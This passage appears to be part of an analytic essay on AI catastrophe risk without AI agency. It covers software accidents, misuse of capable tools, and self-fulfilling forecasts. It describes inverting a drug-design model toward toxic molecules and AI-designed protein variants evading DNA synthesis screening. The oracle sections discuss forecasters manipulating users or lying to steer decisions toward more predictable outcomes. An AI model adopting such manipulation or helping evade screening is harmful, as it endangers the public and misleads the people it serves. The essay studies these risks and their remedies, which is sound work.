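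Whether a model's errors are random affects how much running several copies can reduce accidents. Suppose three copies vote on each decision and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together only about 3 times in 10,000. If they share a fault and always fail together, the vote is still wrong 1 per cent of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced the random part of the error, but noted that this is often impractical for a model that acts in the world, because it cannot undo an action and try again.

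### Whether the software is incidental

Someone might object that the danger in the nuclear cases comes from the weapons and that the software is incidental. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* comes close to this view when it suggests that the choice between old technology and sophisticated AI matters less than the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it.

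Comparing the two Therac machines tests the objection. Both had a dangerous beam and the same software error, but the error killed patients only on the machine whose software had sole control of the beam. The false alarm of June 1980 would have ended very differently if the same arsenal had been set to launch automatically. The weapons determine how much damage is possible, but the likelihood of that damage depends partly on what the software can do without a person or a separate device to stop it.

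The objection is right about the size of the harm, because a simple system can release only the destructive power that people have connected to it. Knight Capital's software lost a large amount of money but killed nobody. Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the risk of accidental nuclear war, which no improvement in software could do. The objection is also right that AI need not increase the risk. A program that compared the 1980 displays with the sensor data might have cancelled the alarm in seconds. But that benefit would disappear if commanders trusted the program so much that they removed the other checks.

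Most of the accidents here fall far short of a catastrophe. The deadliest killed 346 people in two crashes, and the most widespread, the CrowdStrike failure, was largely over within days. Nuclear arsenals are the clearest case where one false signal could lead to mass death in multiple countries within hours. Even then, the outcome would depend on many human decisions after the first launch, and a warning computer could not harm the survivors further.

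## Capable tools in the hands of people who mean harm

When a machine causes harm by accident, the people in charge want to stop it, but someone who intends the harm will choose a target, wait for a good moment, and try again if the first attempt fails. The AI system doesn't need a goal, because the person already has one, and it doesn't need general intelligence if it can supply a skill the person lacks and the person can do the rest.

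### Moving the planning outside the machine

Nick Bostrom popularized a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to produce paperclips. The machine plans well and understands that people might switch it off, so it takes control and turns all the matter it can reach, including human bodies, into paperclips.

In a modified version, the machine is extremely good at optimising production but makes no strategic plans and has no awareness of its situation. A person who wants power directs it. He breaks his scheme into steps the machine can carry out, makes the decisions that need judgement, hides the operation, and puts more copies of it to work as his power grows. If the scheme succeeds, everyone else ends up dead or powerless, as in the original.

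The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has focused on systems that combine great capability with planning and strategic awareness. When someone uses a capable AI system to do harm, the system has only the capability, and the person supplies the planning and strategic awareness. In LawZero's terms, the machine provides the intelligence and the person provides the goal.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a real example on a much smaller scale. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm only carried out its instructions. People spent years choosing the target and gathering intelligence about it, and the operation needed the resources of a state. Iran later repaired the damage.

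The paperclip case shows only that a catastrophe without an AI agent is conceivable. It assumes that the machine has enough skill for this, and does not establish whether any real system does.

### Objections to the argument

A machine can play its part in a catastrophe without being an agent itself. The person and the machine together have capability, planning and awareness, so the pair can fairly be called a dangerous agent, but inspectors who tested the machine only for goals of its own would miss the danger.

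When the intent to do harm comes from a person using a machine, laws and police can already act on that person, whereas nobody yet has a reliable way to keep bad goals out of a machine. The person may also leave a trail of messages and purchases, though this helps only if someone is looking. A company can monitor requests to a model on its own servers, but it can't see what people do with a copy they have downloaded. One person can direct only so many machines at once, which is a reason to expect less harm from a directed tool than from a system that directs itself. But large crimes have often needed accomplices, any of whom might lose their nerve or go to the police, and a tool that does their work removes that protection.

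Other critics would call this the familiar problem of dual use, meaning that people can turn a useful technology to harm. The usual reply is that AI systems have a wider range of uses than earlier technologies, cost almost nothing to copy, and keep improving. The point about range applies only to general models, since a protein-design model is about as specialised as a centrifuge. The point about improvement is also weak, because a downloaded model stays the same until someone trains it further. The point about copying is the strongest, because a government that can guard uranium has no way to recall a file. In any case, the objection is only that the problem isn't new, and a dual-use technology can still be dangerous, as nuclear technology is.

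The objection that humanity would recover is harder to answer. Defenders of the argument reply that if one person gained permanent control, everyone else would lose their say over the future, and that this is an existential catastrophe even if most people survive. But they assume the control would be permanent. The person would have to keep power over billions of people, with a machine that can't plan, and arrange for successors who could do the same. Automated surveillance might make this easier, but the paperclip case includes no explanation of how it would be enough.

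The objection is even stronger if the harm comes from a weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists engineered pandemics among the catastrophes from which humanity could eventually recover. As in Sienicki and Sienicki's equation, evidence that a tool makes such a catastrophe more likely does not show whether humanity would recover from it.

Whether learning to align autonomous agents would also solve the problem of misuse, as some people hope, depends on what researchers align them with. A system that faithfully does whatever its user wants would do the same for an attacker. One that refuses harmful requests protects better against misuse, provided it can recognise them and the attacker can't undo its training.

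Much of the argument's urgency comes from assuming that AI systems will become highly skilled well before they can plan. That gap has largely closed for general models, since language models now carry out long tasks as agents. Narrow scientific models are still clearly skilled without being able to plan, and most of the evidence about them comes from chemistry and biology.

### Narrow models and general chatbots

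Chatbots and biological design tools would help an attacker in different ways. Chatbots mainly reduce the skill an attacker needs. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some biological tools could instead advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. Zakaria (2026), in the RAND Europe presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, likewise describes the main risk from design tools as faster development of new biological capabilities.

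Biological AI tools also need different safeguards from chatbots. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse to help with a weapon, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that models of genes and proteins cannot recognize intent or refuse requests. A request to such a model only describes the molecule that somebody wants. Reporting rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing power may also miss these tools. GovAI considers it an open question whether computing power predicts how dangerous a biological tool is, and Zakaria notes that people can build many of these tools with modest resources.

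### A drug-discovery model in reverse

Drug chemists use generative models that propose molecules and score them, taking away points for predicted toxicity. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that when they changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity, the model produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer-drug design, the candidates included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina's team published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

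The model's users chose what it searched for, and switching it to the opposite goal took very little work. The change did not give the model any intent to hurt people.

The team did not make or test any of the molecules. The toxicity scores were predictions, and a molecule predicted to be deadly may be unstable or impossible to make. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that the study showed how easily people can redirect such a model and how many candidates the search then yields, but not that any particular candidate is toxic.

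In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay called the prospect of AI-invented chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough of them. This is a good point about the known agents on the list, because nobody needs a model to learn that they exist, but it is weaker for new substances, which might not appear on any list of controlled chemicals. Even a new poison harms only the people it reaches, though, so this study is weak evidence for a catastrophe across many countries.

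### Viruses that infect bacteria

Researchers worry more about biology because a contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. The accidents with automated systems involved destructive power that people had already built up, but a pathogen that spreads well could do enormous damage from a very small start.

A genome language model learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, by predicting what comes next in a sequence. Researchers used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes based on that of a small virus that infects bacteria. Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the designs produced working viruses when built and tested. These viruses killed *E. coli* bacteria in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes them as the first results of AI design at the scale of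 a whole genome.

The result shows that a model with no goals or understanding can write the instructions for something that reproduces. But it concerned one small, well-studied family of viruses, none of which infects people. Chan and colleagues distinguish several achievements that news reports often treat as one: predicting a protein's structure, designing a protein or a gene, producing a viable organism, and producing a hazardous one. To cause a pandemic, a virus would have to multiply in people, spread between them and make them seriously ill, and designing a new sequence does not ensure any of this. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed that it worked.

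Evo 2's developers trained it without data on viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. Leaving out data therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it, especially when anyone can download the model and the developers no longer control it.

### Screening orders for DNA

To make a designed protein, a laboratory usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies use software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences and flags close matches. AI design tools could defeat this check because proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes and sometimes do the same job.

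A Microsoft-led team tested the screening software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in *Science*. The researchers generated about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, working entirely on computers. The software caught nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. One tool flagged only about 23 per cent of the altered versions, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The companies then updated their software.

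| Stage | What the figure covers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | One tool, altered proteins | About 23% |
| After the update | Average across tools, altered proteins | About 72% |
| After the update | Average across tools, only versions judged likely to work | 97% |

The first two figures come from eWeek and the last from the team's own account, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The 97 per cent matters most for safety because an attacker can't use a harmful protein that has stopped working. However, the researchers used computer predictions to decide which versions were likely to work. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, it is unclear whether the altered proteins kept their function.

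In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. They concluded that design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and escaped detection. Checking the designs also took considerable time, money and technical skill.

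Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) confirmed in July, in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, that the updated software still works against widely used design tools. But they expect the software to fail if future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Screening would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no such system is yet practical for companies to use.

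James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. That is reassuring about the number of attempts, but less informative about how much harm one success could do. A company's records would also not include any attempt its software missed.

### How many tools are dangerous and who can get them

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found about 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools, developed in 76 countries. Their researchers rated 57 leading tools for dangerous capabilities and for how easily people could obtain and use them. They put 13 in the highest category of concern and 15 in a middle category that called for case-by-case review, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Some of the 13 could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade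 immunity.

Eight of the 13 tools were fully open source. Chan and colleagues report that the assessment found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, so developers were not systematically restricting the riskiest tools. Another survey, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

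These ratings are judgements about what the tools could contribute, not estimates of the probability of an attack. Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools in greater depth. The tools also help scientists design vaccines and medicines. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a proposal to restrict only the data most relevant to misuse and to give legitimate scientists tiered access to it. Much of the drug industry's data is already private, so the scheme would mainly affect universities and research institutes.

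### What a design leaves undone

An attacker who has a design for a weapon still needs materials, equipment, the skill to make it, and ways to test and deliver it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. Its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, a terrible crime but very far from a catastrophe in the sense used here. The cult's failures show that wanting to cause mass death is not enough, but they are less reassuring about AI, because expertise was part of what the cult lacked and AI might supply it.

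Some invented numbers show why it matters which steps a system helps with. Suppose that a project has five steps, including the design, and that an amateur has a 10 per cent chance of managing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. A perfect design tool makes one step certain and raises the chance to 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A chatbot that merely doubles the chance at every step raises it to 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. Modest help with everything therefore does more for the amateur than perfect help with the design.

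An expert with a 90 per cent chance at each of the other four steps and a 10 per cent chance at the design has an overall chance of 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7 per cent. The perfect design tool raises it to about 66 per cent. The tool multiplies both people's chances by ten, but only the expert becomes likely to succeed. Real steps are not independent, since someone who is good at one laboratory task is usually good at others. Still, the calculation fits the view of Chan and colleagues that states and other well-equipped groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, but that even a small gain for them could matter more.

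Almost all the experiments on how far AI lowers these barriers have tested general chatbots. Two early studies, by OpenAI and RAND, found that chatbots gave no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone in planning a biological attack. Later studies tested models' practical knowledge. In one test on troubleshooting virology experiments, the leading model answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

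However, knowing the answer is different from doing the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble parts of virus research. Of the 77 with access to chatbots, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

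With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots could have made success much less likely or more than doubled its chance. There were signs that chatbots helped with single tasks. Among the people who stayed for the whole study, 51 of 64 chatbot users grew cells in culture, compared with 40 of 64 in the other group. The chatbots tested are now more than a year old, and newer models are much more capable.

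The difference was large on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chan and colleagues compared novices who could use language models with novices who could use only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate. In one of the harder tasks, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper at the start, which probably made the models look less useful than they otherwise would have.

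Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagree with the reassuring reading of such results. They argue that models can already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons, and that the usual tests are too narrow to reveal this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a study in which models without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless stand-in tasks. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added precautions to a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic did so because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice make a weapon.

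The laboratory trial is the best direct evidence about novices, and it suggests that a lack of manual skill was still a serious obstacle for those using the chatbots of mid-2025. It is a poor guide to what people with some training could do, because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system that planned gene-editing experiments, which junior researchers then carried out successfully.

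### General models that operate narrow ones

The distinction between chatbots and design tools becomes less useful when a chatbot can operate the tools. Running a specialist biological tool once required programming skill and enough knowledge of biology to choose the right settings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in July 2026 that AI agents can already choose and run several such tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, a general language model, working by itself, designed new proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests.

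Machines are taking over some of the manual work too. In three experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA, and the DNA had the expected sequences. This was a limited task in a well-equipped laboratory. Someone without such a laboratory would gain little from the scripts, and would still have to obtain the materials and test whether the product worked.

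The Belfer Center at Harvard says the risk comes from combining AI models, biological data and manufacturing, since each is useful alone but together they can turn a digital design into a physical product. A general agent that runs a design tool and a robot can do more than the agent or the design tool can alone. An attacker using such an agent needs less skill, but still has to supply the intent and, for now, much of the equipment.

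## How a system that only answers questions affects events

An answer can do harm even when everyone who reads it means well, unlike a weapon design, which does harm through somebody who wants a weapon. Suppose a trusted forecasting system can do nothing but display a number, and it displays a high probability that a bank is about to fail. Customers will sensibly withdraw their money, and the withdrawals may cause the bank to fail.

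### The oracle proposal

Researchers proposed oracles, systems that only answer questions, as a way to make very capable AI safer. *Thinking inside the box* considered the idea because giving a powerful system good goals had proved harder than expected. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. One danger, according to the summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in *Superintelligence 15*, is that someone may misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended.

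Isolating an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, does not remove the danger, because its answers still reach people. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the isolation is perfect, so that the system can affect the world only through what it tells people, and point out that this is still an effect. Operators could prevent this by never reading the answers, but then they would have no reason to build an oracle.

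Armstrong and O'Rourke mostly worry about an extremely capable oracle that manipulates its users into giving it more control. Such an oracle would be an agent with an aim beyond answering the question. A much simpler system can also push events in a harmful direction if its developers reward it for accurate forecasts and people act on those forecasts.

### Rewarding an honest forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but may report any probability p. The rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than p = q, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The log likelihood that developers use to train classifiers and language models is strictly proper. So is the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event is

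1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens, and 1 − 2p² if it does not.

Averaging over the two outcomes and rearranging gives an expected score of

[1 − 2q(1 − q)] − 2(p − q)².

The last term is a penalty for misreporting, which is zero when p = q. The part in square brackets measures how predictable the event is, from 1 if it is certain or impossible down to 0.5 if it is as likely as not. A weather forecaster scores better in a desert than on a coast with changeable weather, but can't change the weather in either place, so the best policy is to report q.

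This reasoning assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper on scoring rules. The assumption is often false. A forecast of inflation changes what people buy, a forecast of crime changes where the police go, and a route-planning app that recommends an empty road helps to fill it. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to a forecast that changes the chance of the event it predicts.

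If forecasts are performative, the forecaster can also affect the part of the score in square brackets by making the event easier to predict.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system publishes the chance p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After the newspaper publishes p, the chance of a run is

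f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The curve is invented, but its shape is plausible, with high forecasts causing panic and low ones keeping people calm. If p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, one of the brackets is zero, so f(p) = p. These three forecasts are self-consistent, meaning each is accurate once people have read it.

| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected quadratic score |
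|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Forecasting a 100 per cent chance of a run earns the highest score. The forecast is slightly wrong, since a run follows only 94.6 per cent of the time. But the misreporting penalty is just 2 × 0.054², or about 0.006, while the panic makes the outcome more predictable and so raises the part in square brackets from 0.82 to about 0.898. The log score penalises false certainty much more heavily, but the best forecast under it is still about 97 per cent, and a run then follows about 94 per cent of the time.

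A forecaster that maximises its score will therefore choose the forecast that ruins the bank, even though nothing in the score refers to banks or ruin. If the newspaper's readers were a little easier to reassure and a little harder to frighten, forecasting no run would score best, and the same forecaster would protect the bank. Its makers could not tell from the scoring rule whether it would ruin or protect the bank, because that depends on the readers.

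The example also shows how a predictor can have a goal. LawZero's classifier had none because its reports only followed the frequencies in the data. But if a forecaster's reports change the frequencies, maximising the same score will lead it to favour some outcomes over others, so it has a goal in LawZero's sense.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely accurate

An accurate forecast exists whenever people's response to forecasts is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Herbert Simon was among those who proved this in 1954. For a yes-or-no event, the true chance can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the chance must equal the forecast at some point from 0 to 1.

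But an accurate forecast seldom gets the best score. Suppose the newspaper's system moves from the self-consistent forecast of 90 per cent to 91 per cent, and the chance of a run rises to about 90.6 per cent. The forecast is now wrong by 0.4 percentage points, but the penalty is negligible because the scoring rule squares the error. The run also becomes more predictable, and this gain, which is proportional to the change, raises the score by about 0.01. The same thing happens at any self-consistent forecast between 0 and 100 per cent, unless the forecast is exactly 50 per cent or a slight change in it would not affect how people respond.

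Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version. For any strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough, if the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a wide class of smooth responses, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both self-consistent and best-scoring. They also show that the problem remains when forecasts influence the world so weakly that only one self-consistent forecast exists.

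The forecast's error is limited if people respond weakly to it. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most half the sensitivity of the event's true chance to the forecast. For example, if raising the forecast by 10 points never moves the true chance by more than 2 points, the sensitivity is at most 0.2, so the best-scoring forecast is at most 10 points out. Oesterheld and colleagues found cases in their simulations that reach this limit.

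They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear responses and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them, dropping the rest because the calculation took too long. The average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A forecast that puts one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low is about that far off. The outcomes in these simulations responded fairly strongly to the forecasts, so 0.10 is not an estimate of how wrong real forecasters would be.

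A better scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error arbitrarily small. However, such a rule has to penalize a mistake at some probabilities exponentially more than the same mistake at others, so a system trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a level that depends on how strongly people respond to the forecast.

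Even a rule that guaranteed self-consistent forecasts would not protect the bank. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 90 per cent are both honest and receive the same quadratic score. Accuracy helps people who have to act on a forecast, but it gives no reason to prefer the accurate forecast under which the bank survives.

### How much harm a forecast could do

A forecast can do only as much harm as the people who respond to it. Depositors can bring down a bank, which is far short of a catastrophe, but governments can do much more harm. If two hostile governments each relied on forecasts of an attack by the other, a forecast that an attack was likely could lead one of them to put its forces on alert, and the alert would be good evidence for raising the other side's forecast. In June 1980, a faulty circuit caused a false missile warning that also put forces on alert, though the circuit had not been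 trained with rewards.

The most extreme worry is that a forecaster would score better in a world where very little happens. Hudson (2024) remarks in *Joint Scoring Rules* that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". But a forecaster can choose only among outcomes that its readers' responses would bring about, and people who read a forecast of their own deaths would mostly try to prevent them. To bring those deaths about, the forecaster would have to mislead its readers about where their actions were taking them, which requires far more knowledge of people than the newspaper's system needs.

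Many alarming forecasts are self-defeating for this reason. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads policy makers to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. In their simplified version, policy makers act whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50 per cent, and their action always works. No forecast can then be accurate, because a forecast above 50 per cent prevents the cases and one at or below 50 per cent lets them happen. Simon's result doesn't apply because it requires continuity, and the policy makers' response changes abruptly at 50 per cent. A forecaster whose warning saved lives would get a poor score, so training on that score would discourage such warnings.

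### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main remedy is the counterfactual oracle. After the system answers a question, a random device decides whether people see the answer. Usually they do, and the system gets a reward of zero whether or not the answer was right. Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the event and then scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

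In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use diagrams of cause and effect to explain why a counterfactual oracle works. In an ordinary question-answering system, the answer can affect the world, and the state of the world affects the reward. The system can therefore raise its reward by changing the world, for instance by predicting a company's bankruptcy and so scaring off its investors. A counterfactual oracle's reward doesn't depend on the state of the world when people read its answer, and its answer can't affect the world when the device hides it. The oracle therefore never has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do it.

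The best policy for such a system is to report what would happen if nobody read the answer, which may differ from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people saw it, the profit was 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For example, company 20 would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If the oracle published a forecast of 6, the company made

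0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

During training, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. Once the network has learned to predict perfectly what companies earn when their forecasts are hidden, every profitable company earns 30 per cent more than its published forecast. The only forecast for company 20 that would come true after publication is 10.5, and a counterfactual oracle is not rewarded for reporting it.

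The design has other drawbacks. The system learns only from hidden answers, so if the device hides one answer in a hundred, the system gets one chance to learn per hundred questions. Whenever an answer is hidden, the people who asked have to do without it. They can't ask a second oracle, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. An automatic process also has to be able to check the answers. To check whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody would have to try it in the cases where nobody had seen the oracle's advice.

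### Limiting what the answer can be

Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". This leaves it hardly any scope for persuasion. It must also pursue only the reward for its current answer, because a long series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful message. For the same reason, two oracles that each supply half of a longer answer may be unsafe together, unless the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

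This design can handle some questions that the counterfactual oracle can't, because people read the answer and can judge the result themselves. For example, a funder could ask which research project on a list is most promising, fund that project and a randomly chosen one, and reward the oracle based on how much better its choice turned out.

However, restricting the system to a short list of answers gives almost no protection against self-fulfilling forecasts. If the question is whether there will be a bank run, the one-word answer "yes" is enough to start one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

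### Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

Another remedy is to ask what will happen under each possible response. In the Covid example, a forecaster could predict many cases without social distancing and few with it. Both statements remain true whatever officials decide after reading them. Boeken and colleagues show that an accurate forecast of this kind always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it specifies.

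The forecaster can still gain by influencing which response people choose. Hudson explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which works equally well for two medical treatments. Suppose that treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B cures a quarter, and that a doctor uses whichever has the better forecast. The forecaster gets a log score for the treatment the doctor uses. If it reports honestly, the doctor chooses A, and its expected score is

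0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

If it falsely reports that A cures only 20 per cent, the doctor chooses B. The forecaster's honest report of 25 per cent for B then earns

0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ −0.56,

which is better. Patients get the worse treatment because its results are easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie about A, because nobody receives it.

Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each on how much better it does than the other. If the doctor chooses the more predictable treatment, both forecasters' scores rise by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage. Lying also becomes risky. Suppose one forecaster reports 20 per cent for A, the other honestly reports 50 per cent, and the doctor goes by the more favourable forecast for each treatment. The doctor then uses A, and the honest forecaster beats the liar by about 0.22 on average. Hudson proves that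 in every equilibrium the decision maker chooses the best action and both forecasts for it are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring has that effect, so developers are unlikely to get the benefit by accident.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training rewarded models for influencing the decision. An ordinary model became better at forecasting the outcomes of the actions the decision maker chose but worse at forecasting the outcomes of actions in general, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Models trained in competition kept improving on both measures. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

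The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which real ones never do. The list of actions also has to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the forecaster free to influence what the professor orders there.

### Reporting every answer that would hold

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions, which ask an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. The person asking knows they will read the answer, so they are asking about a world they won't be in. If the reader's beliefs affect the outcome, the answer describes the wrong world. The objection is strong for a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will survive the week, but weaker for a regulator deciding whether to issue a forecast, who needs to know what would happen without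 one.

Heitzig wants to stop an oracle from choosing between several answers that would each come true if given. Its answers may still influence events, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what it says. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and investors will see the answer too. An answer of 10, 80 or 90 per cent would become correct once announced. If the oracle picks one of these, it decides the company's future on grounds that the question did not supply.

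Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, instead of a single number. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, C′. If f(C′) is the chance of the event when they do, the set has to satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The equation means that whichever part of the answer people act on, the resulting chance is in the set, and that every number in the set can come about in this way. Many sets may satisfy the equation, but by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, one of them is contained in all the others. The oracle always reports that smallest set, so it can't choose among the solutions.

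The oracle's answer is easiest to understand when it may report only intervals and people never react more extremely to a range than to the single values in it. Suppose the newspaper's bank has a 30 per cent chance of a run without a forecast. Announcing 30 per cent would reduce the chance to 24.6 per cent, announcing that figure would reduce it again, and repeated corrections would bring it towards 10 per cent. The oracle therefore reports "between 10 and 30 per cent". If the chance without a forecast were 70 per cent, repeated corrections would raise it towards 90 per cent, and the oracle would report "between 70 and 90 per cent".

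That second report would frighten depositors about as much as a single high number, so the method removes the system's discretion without making the bank safer. The method also requires the system to estimate how people would react to reports it never makes, although it gets data only on the report it does make. An alternative rule includes every self-consistent answer, but this gives the founder a range from 10 to 90 per cent, from which she will learn very little. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, and supports the proposal with proofs and worked examples rather than a trained system.

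### When training creates the incentive

A forecasting system has an incentive to influence events only if people see its forecast before the event and the event determines the forecast's score. The process that shapes the system must also favour forecasts that score well, even when part of the score comes from the forecast's own influence on the event.

Ordinary text prediction doesn't meet these conditions. The training documents already exist, so the model's predictions can't change the next word, and the model can improve its log score only by predicting better. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a system trained purely on historical data may never learn to account for the effects of its forecasts.

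Retraining a system on fresh events need not create the incentive either. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, and uses that frequency as its next forecast. Each correction treats the frequency as a fact to match, as in training that ignores consequences. A forecast that starts at 50 per cent drops to 47.6 per cent and eventually approaches 10 per cent, while one that starts at 70 per cent rises to 71.8 per cent and approaches 90 per cent. The system has no incentive to cause a run, and its forecast ends up accurate either way, but the bank will probably fail if the forecast starts above 60 per cent.

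Hudson lists four ways the incentive could arise even if developers never deliberately train a system on the effects of its forecasts. The system might search through possible answers and choose the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep the systems that score best, which could include some that score well because of their influence. A system trained on historical data might behave differently once it is in use and can detect that its answers affect events. Finally, developers might build powerful systems by some method other than today's gradual adjustment of a network.

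Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, in a passage that *Superintelligence 15* quotes, that a very capable oracle needs goals because it has to decide how to think, what to learn and which of countless possible answers to give. The argument is plausible for a system that plans its own research. It is much weaker for one that computes an answer in a fixed number of steps, because such a system may never compare answers by the effects of giving them.

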